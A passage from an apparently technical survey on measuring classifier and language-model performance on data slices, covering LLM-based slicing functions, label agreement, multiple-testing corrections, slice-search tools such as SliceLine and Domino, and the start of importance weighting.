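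Results also differed widely between datasets. The best version averaged 0.92 on HateCheck, where each comment was written to be about one group. On CivilComments, which contains comments by real readers, the best average was 0.59, and no version scored above 0.33 on comments that mention men.

### Newer models and cheaper filters

Both of SemSlicer's models are now out of date. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models on selecting the rows of a table that meet a written condition, such as restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. When the models judged one row at a time, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had an average F1 of 0.94, and Qwen3-Max had 0.93. Putting all the rows into one prompt cut the cost by at least four fifths. GPT-5's F1 barely changed, but Claude's fell to 0.85.

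Three experts had checked that each of these conditions had only one possible reading, which made them easier in that respect than "related to Christians". Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used less clear-cut criteria. They took yes-or-no tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains moral rhetoric, and gave the same instructions to 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and themselves. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 when compared with them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

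The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did. Nakamura and colleagues had deliberately avoided discussing difficult cases with each other, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Still, a developer who would otherwise pay crowdworkers to mark a slice has little reason to expect better labels from them than from a model.

Prices have changed too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev made about 5,000 judgements on whether texts met written criteria, for six cents in total. Three general-purpose models cost between 29 and 325 times as much. On the two datasets with only yes-or-no criteria, Jev was right 81% and 77% of the time, and the other three were right between 70% and 80% of the time. Jev's probabilities on those two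 datasets were also fairly well calibrated, which helps developers who want to weight examples by their probability of belonging to a slice.

Calling a large model on every text is still expensive for big datasets. Database companies now build such yes-or-no questions, called semantic filters, into their query languages. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) reports that one filter on a million-row table can trigger hundreds of thousands of calls. The usual solution is a cascade. A small model scores every text, the system accepts texts with high scores and rejects those with low scores, and a large model decides the rest.

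Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, compared four such systems and gave a simple formula for their accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (share the small model settles) × (its error rate on that share)

If the small model settles 80% of the texts and disagrees with the large model on 5% of those, accuracy is 0.96. This accuracy measures agreement with the large model, so it leaves out any mistakes the large model makes. For a rare slice, separate targets for precision and recall, which some of these systems accept, are safer than an accuracy target, because a cascade could meet an accuracy target by labeling every comment as outside the slice.

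### Whether the slices exposed the same failures

A developer might accept a poor F1 if the slice still shows where the model under test is weak. Yang and colleagues checked this with the version that used the template and eight examples answered by GPT-4. For each of the 26 slices, they compared the tested model's accuracy on the slice with its accuracy on the whole dataset, and tested statistically whether chance could explain the difference. They did this once with the recorded members and once with the texts that SemSlicer flagged.

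Seven slices had significantly low accuracy based on the recorded membership. SemSlicer's slices identified all seven, along with one false positive. The table shows the difference between each of these eight slices' accuracy and the dataset average, in percentage points.

| Slice | SemSlicer's F1 | Gap on recorded members | Gap on flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck: trans | 0.95 | −16.1 | −16.7 |
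| HateCheck: disabled | 0.67 | −22.1 | −20.7 |
| HateCheck: gay (false alarm) | 0.70 | +1.2 | −5.6 |
| CivilComments: female | 0.43 | −6.2 | −4.1 |
| CivilComments: homosexual | 0.41 | −10.7 | −5.7 |
| CivilComments: muslim | 0.73 | −6.2 | −5.0 |
| CivilComments: black | 0.69 | −18.5 | −14.5 |
| CivilComments: white | 0.79 | −12.1 | −15.4 |

Five of the seven real gaps shrank, as the (p − q) formula predicts for errors unrelated to the tested model's mistakes. We can check how closely the formula fits for three of the CivilComments slices, because only one set of whole numbers matches the rounded percentages that Yang's team published.

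| Slice | Members | Flagged | Members among flagged | Gap if errors were unrelated | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 29 | 98 | 26 | −2.8 | −5.7 |
| black | 48 | 62 | 38 | −11.3 | −14.5 |
| white | 86 | 64 | 59 | −11.1 | −15.4 |

All three measured gaps are about three or four points larger than the formula predicts. This could mean that the toxicity classifier also struggles with the comments that SemSlicer wrongly flags. But the flagged comments contain only 12, 13 and 14 classifier mistakes, compared with about 9, 11 and 11 expected if SemSlicer's errors were unrelated to the classifier's. The two or three extra mistakes per slice could easily be luck, including those that make the "white" gap grow.

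The small numbers also help explain how a slice with an F1 of 0.41 passed the detection test. SemSlicer flagged 98 comments for "homosexual", more than three times the 29 recorded members. The wrongly flagged comments roughly halved the gap, but a test on 98 comments can detect a smaller gap than a test on 29.

The false alarm is probably a case of related error. HateCheck has separate slices for gay and trans people, and a language model could reasonably answer yes when asked whether a comment about trans people is "related to gay". The classifier's accuracy was 70.6% on the gay slice but only 53.3% on the trans slice. If SemSlicer had flagged every comment in both slices and nothing else, its F1 for "gay" would have been 0.70 and the classifier's accuracy on the flagged comments would have been 63%, close to the published 0.70 and 63.8%. On this reading, the classifier did have a weakness,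 but the slice had the wrong name. A developer would probably notice this by reading the flagged mistakes, but would collect more training data about gay people if they read only the table of scores.

### Disagreement over who belongs

These F1 scores measure agreement with the crowdworkers' labels, which are assumed to be correct. Because precision was low on some CivilComments slices, Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that SemSlicer had flagged and the crowdworkers had not. They judged that 24 belonged in the slices. Some of these referred to "Pride" without naming gay people, and others mentioned scripture or church without naming Christians.

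With a sample of 40, the share of real members could be from about 45% to 74%. The people rereading the comments had also built the tool, and because the sample contained only the tool's apparent false positives, rereading could only improve its score. The effect may still be large. If 60% of the 72 comments counted as false positives for "homosexual" were real members, slice precision would rise from 0.27 to 0.70. The 10.7-point gap, which is based on only 29 comments, would also no longer be the true gap.

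Part of the disagreement arises because the crowdworkers and the model answered different questions. The crowdworkers recorded which groups a comment mentions, while SemSlicer's template has the model judge whether the comment is related to a group. For example, a comment about church repairs is related to Christianity but mentions no Christians. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, concluded that written guidelines have to say whether implicit mentions count.

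Nakamura and colleagues measured the effect of better instructions. On one task, which asked whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics, agreement among the three researchers was only 0.27. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement rose to 0.64. Several of the models then agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. A developer using a small slicing model may therefore need to keep the definition short as well as clear.

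Human labels are not always more accurate than a model's. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people and models on a harder task, marking the exact words that contain an error or a piece of propaganda. The researchers reread samples of both groups' marks and judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, compared with 45.3% of the human ones.

Some comments remain borderline however carefully the developer writes the definition. Nakamura and colleagues suggest finding them by running several models, since the models disagreed much more often on texts that also divided the researchers. They then calculate each result twice, with all the ambiguous texts included and with all of them left out. Suppose 440 comments clearly belong to the religion slice and the toxicity classifier gets 320 of them right. Another 60 are borderline, and it gets 30 of those right. The slice then makes up between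 4.4% and 5% of the 10,000 comments. Accuracy on the slice is lowest, at 0.68, if the developer includes only the borderline comments that the classifier gets wrong, and highest, at 0.74, if the developer includes only those it gets right. This range is narrow enough to show that the classifier does worse on the slice than on the rest, whichever borderline comments the developer includes.

Sometimes a developer discovers what a slice should contain only after seeing one. Yang's team worked with a researcher who was studying how well language models' judgements of social situations match those of people from different backgrounds. The researcher wanted to slice the texts by subject, so the team ran SemSlicer with six criteria, including "gender", "age" and "religion". Many texts in the "gender" slice merely contained words such as "he" or "she". These texts fit the instruction, but the researcher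 realised that the slice should contain texts in which one person has power over another because of gender.

The team replaced the criterion with "power imbalance" and made two narrower slices for imbalances related to gender and to age. Making all three slices took seven minutes. The researcher now agreed with most of the selections. On texts about age-related power imbalance, the model's judgements agreed most with those of millennials and much less with those of people over 40, a pattern the researcher had not seen in the full dataset. This is one person's experience in a session with the tool's creators, but it would have been hard to get the same slice from a list of keywords.

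Changing the question is also risky if the developer can already see the scores. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. By picking one model and one of a few paraphrased prompts, they could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect. A developer who rewrites the criterion until a gap appears is doing the same thing, even with honest intentions. It is safer to settle the wording on a sample of texts with the tested model's scores hidden.

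### Blind spots shared with the tested model

Like a keyword rule, a language model uses the same text as the model under test, and it may also have learned from much of the same data. It could therefore misjudge slice membership for the same comments that the tested model gets wrong.

Language models also share mistakes outside the panels of judges that Kohli and Hossain's team tested. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the general-purpose models repeated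 96% of a sample of Jev's most confident errors, about twice the share expected if their errors were independent, even though Jev works quite differently from those models.

In these studies, though, both models answered the same question. A slicing model decides whether a comment is about Muslims, while the classifier being tested decides whether it is toxic. Even if the two models would share many mistakes on any one question, the slicing model's membership errors might not fall on the comments that the classifier gets wrong. None of these studies makes the relevant comparison, which is between the classifier's accuracy on the members that the slicing model catches and its accuracy on those it misses.

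The slicing model and the classifier are likely to share a blind spot for coded language. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) examines dog whistles, expressions that sound innocent to most people but carry a hostile meaning for a particular audience. Toxicity detectors often miss them, and language models have difficulty interpreting them. Suppose 60 of the 500 comments in the religion slice use such code, and the classifier gets only 12 of them right. A slicing model that selects exactly the other 440 has perfect precision and a recall of 0.88. But it leaves out the comments the developer most needs to see, and the classifier's measured accuracy is 0.77 (338 of 440) instead of 0.70 (350 of 500).

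Language could have a similar effect. *Universal NER v2* (2026) had three models mark names of people, places and organisations in several languages. In Hebrew and Korean, all three marked 30% to 60% fewer names than human annotators did. If a classifier is also weaker in those languages, a slicing model with the same weakness would leave many of the classifier's mistakes out of the slice.

The bias can also make measured accuracy too low, as it can with a keyword pattern. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on comments about gay people. The detector Perspective correctly identified 87 hateful comments but also marked 508 harmless ones as hateful, and most of those 508 contained the word "gay". A slicing model would produce this bias if it found the comments containing that word but missed indirect references to gay people.

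High accuracy in the slicing model doesn't rule out either problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug study in which an annotator reads patient notes to find side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. With an annotator who was right 85% of the time and made random mistakes, the estimate was 0.62. Two other annotators were right about 94% of the time, but one mostly missed side effects in treated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other mostly missed them in untreated patients, which gave 1.43. These annotators labelled the outcome instead of the group, but a slicing model can distort a comparison in the same way if its errors depend on whether the tested model is right.

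Developers can run the same criterion through a second model. Yang and Wang found that leading models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of questions on a broad knowledge test, so a second model may well select different comments. If the slice gap changes a lot, at least one of the two slices is unreliable, but if it stays the same, both models may still have missed the same members. Adding more models would not correct mistakes they share, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. Checking the slice against comments that people have read, or against a function that uses evidence other than the text, would be more independent.

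The danger is greater when a language model also supplies the correct answers for the task. Kim and colleagues had one model grade others and found that it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models' threshold for calling a comment hateful depends on which group the comment targets. If a toxicity classifier and the model supplying the correct answers share a bias about a group, the classifier's mistakes about that group will count as correct. The slice gap could then disappear even if the slicing function finds every member of the slice.

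## Small slices, many slices and automatic search

Even a slicing function that never makes a mistake gives an uncertain result if the slice is small. Suppose it flags 30 comments and the classifier is right on 24 of them, an accuracy of 0.80. Thirty other comments from the same slice could easily have given 21 right answers, or 27. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, using a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For an accuracy a measured on n examples, one common version, the Wilson interval, has the limits

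[a + z²/(2n) ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 24 out of 30, the limits are 0.63 and 0.90. If the classifier's accuracy on the rest of the data is 0.95, the developer can conclude that it does worse on the slice, but can't tell whether the difference is 5 points or 32. Getting the margin down to about five points either way would take roughly 250 comments.

The interval allows only for chance in which examples ended up in the test set, not for slice-label errors, which a larger test set leaves in place. For the looser pattern with unrelated errors, where flagged accuracy is 0.825 and true accuracy on the slice is 0.70, the developer might see this with test sets of different sizes:

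| Flagged comments | Right answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33 | 0.68 to 0.91 |
| 600 | 495 | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 49,500 | 0.82 to 0.83 |

The interval from 40 comments is wide enough to include 0.70. The intervals from the two larger test sets exclude it, so the extra comments make the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

### Testing many slices

Suppose a classifier does equally well on every kind of comment, and a developer compares 100 slices with the rest of the data. If the developer calls a gap significant when chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, about five of the 100 slices will wrongly look like failures. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, point out that eight tests already give a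 34% chance. The same calculation would give 74% for the 26 slices on which Yang's team tested SemSlicer.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 slices, a gap is significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.05% of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real failures harder to detect. If a slice has 100 comments and accuracy elsewhere is 0.90, a gap of 6 points is significant in a single test, but with the correction the gap has to be more than 10 points.

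The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it tolerates some false alarms among the reported slices. It starts from each slice's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. The developer sorts the p-values of all L slices from smallest to largest, chooses a tolerable share q, and finds the largest rank r for which

p-value at rank r ≤ q × r / L

The procedure reports the first r slices. With 100 slices and q = 0.10, the limits for the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If those p-values are 0.0002, 0.0024 and 0.0028, and no later one meets its limit, the procedure reports all three slices, even though 0.0024 is above its limit. Bonferroni would report only the first. On average, at most 10% of the slices reported by this procedure are false alarms if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

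Slices usually overlap, so their tests are not independent. A comment can mention Muslims, be long and contain a question, and one unlucky mistake on it counts against all three slices. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 100 slices are really ten, each listed ten times under different names. The expected number of false alarms is still five, but the chance of having any falls from over 99% to 40%, and any false alarms come at least ten at a time. A developer who sees ten related slices fail together may mistake one accident for strong evidence. Bonferroni remains valid but is stricter than necessary, because it corrects for 100 tests when only ten are different.

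A permutation test can account for the overlap. The developer shuffles the record of right and wrong answers across the comments, leaves every slice's membership unchanged, and notes the largest gap among all the slices. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the worst gap tends to be when no slice has a real problem. A slice is significant if its actual gap exceeds the largest gap in 95% of the shuffles. Since each shuffle uses the real memberships, ten copies of a slice produce the same threshold as one.

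### Choosing a slice after seeing its errors

Suppose each of 100 slices has 30 comments and the classifier's true accuracy on every slice is 0.80. On the worst-looking slice, it will typically get about 18 comments right, an accuracy of 0.60. The ordinary confidence interval for that slice runs from 0.42 to 0.75 and excludes the true value. The interval would be sound if the developer had chosen the slice in advance, but the developer chose it because its result was bad. On 30 new comments from the same slice, the classifier would probably get about 24 right.

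The same bias appears when a developer notices that several comments the model got wrong contain the word "Turkey" and writes a function for it, because the comments that suggested the idea are all mistakes. To avoid this, the developer can measure the slice on data that played no part in choosing it, for example by splitting the test set in two, looking for weak slices in one part and measuring them on the other. Once the developer changes the function in response to results on the second part, that part no longer gives an unbiased measurement.

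Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how large the effect can be. They compared a language model's error rates on questions with and without each of 34 properties, using 57 questions to search for differences and 58 to check them. In the search set, 20 properties had a difference of at least ten points, but only one, a high density of named entities, passed an uncorrected 5% test. Questions with that property had an error rate 36 points lower than the others. In the check set, the difference was 5 points. The samples are too small to rule out a real difference, but 36 points was almost certainly an exaggeration.

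### Audits with decoys

Repantis and colleagues built JANUS, a procedure for deciding which of many proposed error patterns to report. It starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, which are slicing functions. It measures lift, the error rate on examples with the property minus the error rate on the others, which is the slice gap with the sign reversed. JANUS splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set, then makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels across the discovery set. A decoy has as many members as the original property but no connection to the model's errors, so any lift it shows is due to chance.

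JANUS uses the decoys to set one threshold for the whole list. Let L be the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. For a possible threshold, let R be the number of real properties with a lift at least that large in either direction, and D the number of such decoys. Then

estimated false share = (L / K) × D / R

JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. On the holdout set, the lift of a property that passes must also have the same sign and be at least ten points.

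The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, with three sets of questions. In the set they wrote themselves, the model had to find a renewal code in a packet of linked tables, and it got 102 of 160 questions right. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed three. Indirect questions started from a staff badge, which added two lookups. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, each passing decoy counted as 0.05 of a false finding. Six properties passed at a threshold of 25 points, so JANUS would have allowed up to 12 decoys above it. All six also passed the holdout check.

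| Property of the question | Errors with it | Errors without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +0.67 | +0.48 |
| Three lookups, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Three lookups, indirect question, similar-looking rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +0.44 | +0.34 |
| Three lookups, similar-looking rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +0.27 | +0.42 |
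| Three lookups, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Five of the six properties involve the same difficulty, so they amount to one finding about long chains of lookups. The sixth, about row position, is less certain. When the researchers redrew the split 200 times, JANUS confirmed it only 144 times, compared with all 200 for the three-lookup property.

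The other two sets came from public benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and the model got 84 of 150 right. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the model got 56 of 115 right. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, but confirmed none of them.

The model's errors on the benchmarks may still have a pattern that these audits were too small to confirm. In simulations with one real pattern and audits of the same sizes, JANUS confirmed a 10-point difference between groups of equal size less than 4% of the time. It reached about 80% only when the difference was roughly 36 points with the settings for the first two sets, or 46 points with those for LongBench v2. Audits of this size would not reliably confirm even the 25-point gap in the religion example.

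Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors, so that every reported pattern would be false, and counted how often JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg each reported at least one. Both methods had to pass the same holdout check.

| Audit | Properties | Decoys | JANUS | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 10 | 200 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

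The figure for LongBench v2 is high because 100 decoys are too few for 41 properties. If all 141 properties and decoys are equally meaningless, one of the 41 properties has the largest lift about 29% of the time. No decoy has a lift that large, so the estimated false share is zero and the property passes. The simulated rate before the holdout check was slightly lower, at 23%, probably because the properties overlap and some lifts are tied. In a separate run, raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut the rate of confirmed false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%.

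On the real data, Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.10 selected the same six properties as JANUS, and it also found nothing on the benchmarks. Benjamini–Hochberg seems the safer choice for yes-or-no properties, whose exact p-values are easy to calculate, and the researchers don't claim that JANUS is better. Neither method can detect a misleading name. For example, "answer late" in the MuSiQue audit means that the last supporting paragraph falls in the final 30% of the list.

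### Searching combinations of recorded fields

JANUS can only test slices that somebody has proposed, and active learning, as Zhang's team used it, also starts from a named slice. When nobody knows where a model fails, a program can search for candidate slices.

For tabular data, the obvious candidate slices are combinations of values, such as "country is Japan and device is phone". A standard census dataset with 14 columns has 162 distinct values once numbers are grouped into ranges, which allows up to about 13,000 pairs and 700,000 triples.

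Chung's team built Slice Finder to search them in order. It tests every single value first, then adds one condition at a time, and it stops extending a slice that already shows a problem. A slice has to pass two tests. One is Welch's t-test, which asks whether chance could explain the difference between the slice's average loss and that of the remaining data. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The other test requires a large enough effect size:

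effect size = √2 × (loss on slice − loss on rest) / √(variance on slice + variance on rest)

A value of 1 means the averages differ by about one standard deviation. This second test matters in big datasets, where even trivial differences can be statistically significant. The number of slices to be tested isn't known in advance, so Slice Finder uses a correction called alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test and adds to it after each discovery.

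Chung and colleagues applied Slice Finder to a model that predicts from the census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest problem slice was married people, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58. The next two were husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406), most of whom are also in the married slice. The last two were people with capital gains of exactly $3,103 or $4,386, with 94 and 67 members. The team also tried a decision tree, which splits the data into groups that don't overlap. One of its top five slices needed at least six conditions to describe and contained five people.

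Slice Finder stops once it has found as many slices as the user asked for, so it can miss worse ones further on. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a search that guarantees the highest-scoring slices under a formula that balances error against size:

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (dataset size / slice size − 1)

The user chooses α, the weight on errors, and SliceLine reports only slices with a score above zero. For the 500 religion comments, the slice error rate is 0.30 and the overall rate is 0.0625, a ratio of 4.8. The dataset is 20 times the size of the slice. With α = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 3.8 − 0.05 × 19 = 2.66. With α = 0.80, it is −0.76, so SliceLine would not report the slice.

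Rearranging the formula shows that a slice can score above zero only if it contains more than (1 − α)/α of all the model's errors. At α = 0.95, the value in most of the published experiments, that is 5.3%. A group of 30 comments, all misclassified, would hold only 4.8% of the classifier's 625 errors, so SliceLine would never report it. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe α = 0.5 as the balanced setting, and their algorithm lists it as the default. But at that value a slice would need more than 100% of the errors, so the search can't return anything.

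SliceLine is fast because adding a condition can only remove examples from a slice. If fewer examples than the minimum size come from Japan, the program can skip every combination that includes Japan. The default minimum is 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of 75.6 million distinct values were common enough, and a search through combinations of up to six conditions took under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. PyPI's *Sliceline*, the page for an open-source Python version, shows how little code a search takes:

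```python
slice_finder = Slicefinder()
slice_finder.fit(X, errors)
print(slice_finder.top_slices_)
```

Here `X` is the table of recorded fields and `errors` holds the model's error on each row. A developer can also add the output of slicing functions to the table as columns, so the search covers combinations such as "mentions Islam and is under 20 words".

Sagadeeva and Boehm left out a correction for multiple testing, arguing that large minimum slice sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. Their argument is more convincing for millions of rows than for a small test set. When Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on their 115 LongBench v2 questions, it found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. JANUS had confirmed none of the properties it tested on those questions. SliceLine searched a different set of candidates, so the JANUS result doesn't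 prove that SliceLine's groups arose by chance. But when a search finds such a small group, its high error rate is weak evidence that the model really does worse on that kind of question.

### Clustering examples without recorded fields

Photographs and free text have few useful columns. For these, search programs usually turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together, and look for clusters where the model often fails.

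*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much later work. For photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to place images near text that describes them. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own typical position, correct answer and prediction, so images are grouped together if they look alike and the model being tested makes the same mistake on them. Finally, Domino compares each cluster's average position with thousands of phrases and names the cluster after the closest one.

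Domino technically outputs slicing functions, but they take the correct answer as input as well as the example, so a developer can't apply them to unlabelled data as they could a keyword rule. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice the model failed on, and it found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They scored it mainly by how many of the ten most typical examples in a cluster belonged to the true slice. This measures slice precision on a small selection, so a cluster can score ten out of ten while missing most of the slice.

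In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that slice names from a separate model such as CLIP may have little to do with why the tested model failed. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "blonde hair", and then use only those predictions to choose an answer. CB-SLICE switches each concept on and off to find the ones that most affect the answer on misclassified examples, then clusters those examples by the model's scores for these concepts. It names each cluster after the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move examples out of it.

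The researchers tested it on four image datasets with known weak groups, such as land birds photographed over water. The table compares it with Domino on the same models, first using the ten most typical images in each cluster and then the whole cluster.

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole cluster | CB-SLICE, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
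| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

All the figures are shares of images that belong to the matching weak group. Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE does well partly because it clusters only the model's mistakes, which leaves out many irrelevant images. But because every image in a cluster is an error, the cluster can't show how often the model fails on the group. For example, it can't show that the model classified about 80% of the land birds over water correctly. CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model and a good list of concepts. For Waterbirds, that meant 112 labelled bird features as well as the backgrounds.

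A single right answer is often hard to define for language models, so Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, look for text that one model predicts better than another. They described each of about 80 million words by an embedding of its context and the probabilities that the two models gave it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each description from a few of 3,000 learned features. They kept a feature if one model typically gave clearly higher probabilities to the words that activated it most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, named the features, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad names.

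The method found differences that don't show up in overall scores. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than the base version at predicting the text as a whole, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them. Many of those involved storytelling style, web formatting and particular phrases. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same overall score, but comparisons between these two families produced the most features.

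Tjuatja and Neubig chose the features and measured the differences on the same text, so the differences are probably exaggerated. In one check on new text, they picked eight features about specific strings, such as tabs or "https", and had Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B write 500 texts each. Six of the eight strings were significantly more common in the output of the expected model. A Bonferroni correction to their published p-values would leave three of the six significant, and Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.05 would leave all six.

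### What people read into a cluster

A cluster becomes useful when someone describes it in words, such as "the model misses trains at night", because the developer then knows what data to collect. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether such descriptions are true. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and collected 20 clusters of missed or poorly recognised objects from each of two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot. For comparison, they made 20 more groups by picking the model's errors at random. Fifteen students with experience in machine learning each looked at 12 groups, 20 photographs at a time, and wrote down where they thought the model failed.

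The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description, whether or not the model had recognised the object. They found enough for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the matching photographs than on that kind of object in general, and only 51% met this standard.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
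|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The exact percentages are uncertain because some descriptions counted as incorrect may refer to real weaknesses of less than 20 points, and accuracy measured on 15 to 40 photographs is imprecise. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who acts on a cluster without checking it.

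Descriptions of clusters that looked convincing were no more reliable. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot clusters. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs mislead people because they select for errors within a group. Suppose a dataset has 400 black-and-white photographs of aeroplanes, and the model recognises the aeroplane in 80% of them, the same as in colour photographs, so it misses 80. If a program groups 18 of those misses with two successes, the cluster is coherent and the model's accuracy on it is 10%. People who look at it will probably conclude that the model does badly on black-and-white photographs in general.

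The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each cluster, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the clusters and three different descriptions for 30%.

People who build search tools can reply that the tools only supply hypotheses. Tjuatja and Neubig describe BehaviorBox this way, and Johnson's team recommends checking every description before acting on it. On this view, 73% is a good yield, because reading random errors produced a correct description only 35% of the time. Even a method that uses no dataset can be useful. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images that strongly activate a classifier and uses a language model to describe the classifier's likely biases.

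A written slicing function can carry out the check because it selects examples by their content, regardless of whether the model got them right. Suppose the developer of the toxicity classifier searches half of the test set and finds a cluster of 25 comments, 20 of which the classifier got wrong. The developer reads them as sarcastic remarks about religious holidays, writes that criterion as a question for a language model and applies it to the other half. The function flags 150 comments, and the classifier is right on 132 of them, an accuracy of 0.88 (interval 0.82 to 0.92), compared with 0.94 on the unflagged comments. The weakness seems real, but the measured gap is 6 points, whereas the cluster's accuracy of 0.20 suggested a gap of more than 70.

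If the developer tests ten hypotheses this way, the correction for multiple testing has to cover only those ten. It doesn't have to include the thousands of candidates the search rejected, because the search never used the second half of the data.

The function's own errors still affect the result. If only 60% of the flagged comments are sarcastic remarks about religious holidays, the function misses few such remarks, and its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the true gap is about 10 points. With a worse function, the measured gap could be too small to detect, and the developer would drop a correct hypothesis. A hypothesis can also fail because its wording is too broad. In the digit dataset, CB-SLICE found a cluster in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2. Konforti and colleagues think only certain ways of writing a 3 cause this. A function that flags every 3 on the right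 would mix the misread 3s with many that the model reads correctly, so the developer would need a narrower description and another set of fresh examples to test it on.

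## Predicting performance on new data by reweighting slices

Every slice score so far has come from labelled data. A developer who is about to release the toxicity classifier on a new site has only a batch of unlabelled comments from that site, called the target data. The developer also has labelled comments from the old site, called the source data, and wants to predict the classifier's accuracy on the target data.

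If the share of religion comments rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes, the classifier's overall accuracy falls from 0.9375 to 0.90. But the developer has to estimate the new share with a slicing function, whose mistakes carry over into the predicted accuracy.

### Importance weighting

Recombining the accuracies of the two groups in their new proportions is a simple case of importance weighting, a statistical method that dates back to at least 1952. Each source example x gets a weight that reflects how much more common, or less common, such examples are in the target data:

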